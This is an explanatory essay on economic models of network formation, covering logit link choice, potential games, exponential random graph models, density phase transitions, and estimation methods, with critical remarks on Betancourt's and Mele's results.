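Links are directed, because i can name j as a friend without j naming i, so N agents have N(N − 1) possible links. An agent's action is her list of outgoing links. At each step an ordered pair (i, j) meets at random, and i decides whether to add her link to j if it is missing, or cut it if it exists. All other links stay as they are.

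Betancourt gives payoffs a weight of 1 − σ and shocks a weight of σ, where σ lies between 0 and 1. Agent i changes the link if

(1 − σ)U(new) + σε(new) ≥ (1 − σ)U(old) + σε(old),

where U is her payoff from the whole network. Dividing by σ and rearranging gives

ε(old) − ε(new) ≤ β(U(new) − U(old)), with β = (1 − σ)/σ.

The difference between two Gumbel shocks is logistic, so she changes the link with probability

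1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(new) − U(old)))).

Betancourt's printed formula has one minus this probability, which would make agents avoid profitable changes. The log-odds given shortly afterwards have the correct sign, and the later results depend on them.

The chance that i meets j may depend on the rest of the network, such as how many friends they share, but not on whether the link already exists. This is restrictive, since friends tend to see each other more often than strangers do. If agents reviewed existing links twice as often as missing ones, then by the earlier rule on revision rates they would behave in the long run as if every link were worth (log 2)/β less.

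### Two firms that may trade

In Betancourt's main example, a firm pays c for each outgoing link, and two firms that link to each other trade and earn v each. The potential is v times the number of reciprocated pairs minus c times the number of links. For two firms with c = 1, v = 3 and β = 1:

| Network | Payoffs | Φ | exp(Φ) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.225 |
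| Only firm 1 links | −1, 0 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.083 |
| Only firm 2 links | 0, −1 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.083 |
| Both link | 2, 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.610 |

Mutual trade is a Nash equilibrium when v exceeds c, because a firm that cuts its link saves c and loses v. But mutual trade maximises the potential only when v exceeds 2c. If neither firm has a link, the first to form one pays c and gets nothing in return, and the second then gains v − c by responding, so the potential changes by v − 2c in total.

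When v is between c and 2c, both firms would gain from trading, but very precise firms have no links nearly all the time. With v = 1.5, each firm would gain 0.5 from trade, but at β = 1 they trade only 26% of the time and have no links 43% of the time. A tax that lowered v from 2.1 to 1.9 would end most trade between very precise firms, although trade would still be an equilibrium.

### Which payoffs have a potential

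Betancourt shows that any payoffs from networks can be split into values of sub-structures. An agent's payoff from a network is the sum of the values she assigns to all the sets of links it contains:

Uᵢ(g) = Σ Vᵢ(s), summed over every s contained in g.

A firm's payoff can be split in exactly one way into values for the structures in the network. The value of a structure is its payoff minus the values of all the smaller structures inside it. For firm 1, its own link has a value of −c and firm 2's link has a value of 0. Both links together give it a payoff of v − c, so the value of the reciprocated pair is (v − c) − (−c) − 0 = v.

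The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every structure, all agents with an outgoing link in that structure assign it the same value. The potential is then the sum of these common values over the structures in the network.

This follows from the requirement that players affect each other's incentives equally. When i adds a link, her payoff changes by the total value to her of the structures that the link completes. If k has a link that belongs to some of the same structures, k's link changes i's incentive by the total value to i of the structures containing both links, and i's link changes k's incentive by their total value to k. These totals must be equal in every network, including those with few other links, so i and k must value each such structure equally. Agents who only receive links in a structure can assign it any value, because their choices cannot create or destroy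 it.

Suppose trade is worth 3 to firm 1 and 5 to firm 2. If firm 1 links, firm 2 links, firm 1 cuts its link and then firm 2 cuts its link, the gains to the firm that moves are −1, 4, −2 and 1. These sum to 2 rather than 0, so the game has no exact potential and, by Betancourt's version of the Gibbs result, the process is not reversible. At β = 1, the firms are e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to go through this sequence as through its reverse. If firm 2 paid firm 1 one unit whenever they traded, trade would be worth 4 to each and the game would have an exact potential.

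### Exponential random graph models

Sociologists and statisticians often describe networks with exponential random graph models. These give a network g a probability proportional to

exp(θ₁S₁(g) + θ₂S₂(g) + …),

where each S counts some feature, such as links, reciprocated pairs or triangles. A positive coefficient makes networks with more of that feature more likely, but the formula alone does not explain why.

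Mele (2017), in *A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation*, derives such models from people's choices. In this model a person gets a direct payoff uᵢⱼ from a link to j and an extra mᵢⱼ if j returns it. She also gets vᵢₖ for each friend k of j, and a popularity payoff for each person k who has named her and now gains j as a friend of a friend. With β absorbed into the payoffs, her log-odds of linking to j are

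uᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢmᵢⱼ + Σₖ gⱼₖvᵢₖ + Σₖ gₖᵢvₖⱼ,

where g is 1 for a link that exists and 0 for one that does not.

If the payoffs are linear in some parameters, the potential is a weighted sum of counts of network features, and the long-run distribution is an exponential random graph model whose coefficients are those parameters. Each coefficient is the marginal payoff from one more instance of a feature. If reciprocated pairs have a coefficient of 0.5, the odds that a person links to someone are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as high when he has named her as when he has not. Only β times the payoff can be estimated from the data, so the coefficients are in the units of the shocks.

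The potential requires two symmetry assumptions, which Mele (2010) discusses in *A Structural Model of Segregation in Social Networks*, an earlier paper with the same model. First, both people must get the same extra payoff from a reciprocated link. Second, when i links to j, i must value the benefit to each k who has linked to i exactly as much as k does. Betancourt's condition explains the second assumption. In the chain from k to i to j, both k and i have outgoing links, so they must value the chain equally. Mele defends the first assumption as not too strong and calls the second more technical, but the second seems harder to believe because it requires people to take full account of one particular side effect of their friendships on others.

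A good fit does not show that people choose in this way, because, as Betancourt points out, suitable payoffs exist for any function Φ, and hence for every exponential random graph model. We have to judge the derivation by whether the payoffs it needs are plausible.

The derivation adds a way to predict the effects of a policy. Mele estimated the model on friendships among 1,139 students in 14 American schools. White students valued a white friend less when the school had a larger share of white students, while African American students valued an African American friend more when the school had a larger share of African American students. Mele then simulated swapping students between a school that was 98% white and one that was 96% black. Reducing the white share from 90% to 80% raised expected segregation by 0.20, on an index where 0 means that friendships are independent of race and 1 means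 that none cross racial lines. Segregation was highest at intermediate shares.

These forecasts assume the friendships have had time to reach their new long-run distribution. The largest school had 181 students and therefore 32,580 possible links. It takes about 357,000 meetings on average, or nearly 2,000 per student, for every link to come up at least once. Mele acknowledges that the model implicitly assumes very frequent meetings.

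### Sudden changes in density

In a large network we can often replace the whole distribution with a single number, the density ρ, which is the share of possible links that exist. Suppose each link is worth a to the person who forms it, and each chain of two links is worth b/N to both people with outgoing links in it. Dividing by N keeps the chains from swamping everything else as the network grows. At β = 1 and for b ≥ 0, the long-run density maximises

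aρ + bρ² + H(ρ), where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The first two terms are the potential divided by N², and the entropy H again favours a middling density, which far more networks have. At the maximum,

log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a + 2bρ,

so links are more attractive when there are already many of them. Mele (2017), in the *Supplement to "A Structural Model of Dense Network Formation"*, proves that two competing maxima can exist only if b is above 2 and a is below −2. With b = 3, raising a from −3.1 to −2.9 moves the density from 6% to 94%. Each maximum shifts only slightly, but the other one becomes the higher of the two.

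Betancourt extends this result to other repeated structures and gives an example in which entropy causes the jump. Firms earn v/N^(ℓ−2) from every chain of ℓ firms in which they have an outgoing link, and links cost nothing. The complete network has the highest potential at every positive v, so the jump cannot come from a change in the potential maximiser. The long-run density ρ maximises βvρ^(ℓ−1) + H(ρ). For chains of five firms, the density rises smoothly from 1/2 towards 1 as v increases. For chains of seven, it jumps from about 55% to 97% when βv reaches about 0.69, because a long chain is worth pursuing only when most of its other links are likely to exist. Mele's conditions for two maxima imply that jumps occur only for chains of six or more firms.

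Betancourt presents the trade network as another case, with a jump at v = 2c, but that is wrong at any positive noise level. Its potential is a sum over pairs of firms, so what one pair does is independent of all the others. For any number of firms the density is

(exp(−βc) + exp(β(v − 2c))) / (1 + 2exp(−βc) + exp(β(v − 2c))),

which changes smoothly with v. At βc = 3, the density formula with entropy predicts a jump from 7% to 93%. The true density is 50% at v = 2c and takes from βv = 2.5 to βv = 8.6 to rise from 7% to 93%. The prediction fails because it treats all links as independent, so that a share ρ² of pairs would be reciprocated, whereas a firm here rarely keeps a link that its partner does not return. Only as the noise vanishes does the change become a jump.

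The same objection applies to Betancourt's larger version, which has firms at 100 locations around a circle and link costs that rise with distance. At a positive noise level, each firm's trade fades out gradually with distance, whereas it is supposed to be heavy within a neighbourhood that ends abruptly.

### Estimating payoffs from one network

To compute the probability of an observed network, we need the normalising sum Z, which has 2^(N(N−1)) terms, or about 10²⁷ for ten people. Mele calculates that a computer evaluating a trillion potentials per second would need almost 40 million years to compute this sum, and estimation requires computing Z again for every set of payoffs tested.

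The exchange algorithm, which Iain Murray and colleagues introduced in 2006 and Mele adapted, is one way to avoid computing the normalising sums. It proposes new payoffs, simulates a network from them, and compares the joint probabilities of two pairings. The first pairs the observed network with the current payoffs and the simulated network with the new ones, and the second swaps the payoffs. Both joint probabilities contain the same two normalising sums, which cancel in the ratio. The more the swap raises the joint probability, the more likely the algorithm is to accept the new payoffs.

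The simulation can get stuck near an unlikely density. In the example with a = −3 and b = 3, the limiting formula is equally high at densities of 7% and 93%, but in any finite network the sparse state is far more likely because a chain needs three different people. In Mele's first supplement to the 2017 article, a simulation that started from a complete network and changed one link at a time stayed near 93%. Adding occasional large steps, such as reversing all of one person's links or every link in the network, brought it down to 7%.

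That solves the computing problem, but the data may still be a problem. People also change one link at a time, so a real group with these payoffs could stay at 93% for as long as anyone observed it. The estimation method would then treat the group's network as a draw from a distribution the group had not reached.

Other methods avoid simulation. Mele and Zhu (2017), in *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation*, approximate the distribution by the closest distribution with independent links, which makes Z easy to estimate. They prove that the error in log Z, divided by N², vanishes as the network grows, though part of their bound shrinks only like (log N/N)^(1/5). This factor is 0.42 for 500 people and still 0.11 for a million. In their simulations with 50 to 500 people, the method performed better than the bound suggests. Its estimates had a small bias but, for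 some parameters, varied less than those from the alternatives.

An even simpler method is to run a logit regression of each link on the rest of the network, as if the links were separate observations. Mele and Zhu warn that this can mislead when links depend strongly on one another. Boucher and Mourifié show in *My friend far, far away* (2017) that a simple logit-based estimator is consistent under some conditions, including a weak form of homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people.

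The payoffs cannot always be recovered, even with unlimited computing power. Mele proves that if no side effect of a link is negative, a large network is indistinguishable from one with independent links, so it provides no information beyond its density. A density of 20% could come from a = −1.39 and b = 0, or from a = −1.79 and b = 1. The parameters can be recovered only if at least one side effect is negative and large enough. For instance, a network in which one half of the group sends links only to the other half contains no chains. If people strongly dislike chains, this network has a higher potential plus entropy than any network of uniform density, and the pattern of links then provides information beyond the density.

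Unobserved differences between people create a further difficulty. A student may receive many links because popularity attracts more friends, or because everyone likes her. Mele shows how to add such traits to the potential, though this takes considerable computation, but cites Bryan Graham's conclusion that a single observed network cannot separate their effects from the effects of links on one another. Mele's later *A Structural Model of Homophily and Clustering in Social Networks* instead places people in hidden communities. The resulting networks are sparse and their links only weakly dependent, which makes them more like real social networks than the dense ones above.

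### Agents who do not look ahead

All these models assume that people consider only how a link changes their current payoff. Mele says that forward-looking agents would make the computation much harder and might remove the simple long-run formula. He also suggests that the popularity payoff partly stands in for foresight, since it can reflect how likely others are to link later to the person forming the link. Betancourt doubts that people could form accurate expectations about so many possible networks.

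However, people can look one step ahead without foreseeing whole networks. With v = 1.5 and c = 1, a patient firm might pay for a one-sided link because it expects its partner to reciprocate, and each would then earn 0.5 for as long as they traded. Very precise myopic firms would almost never pay for that first link.
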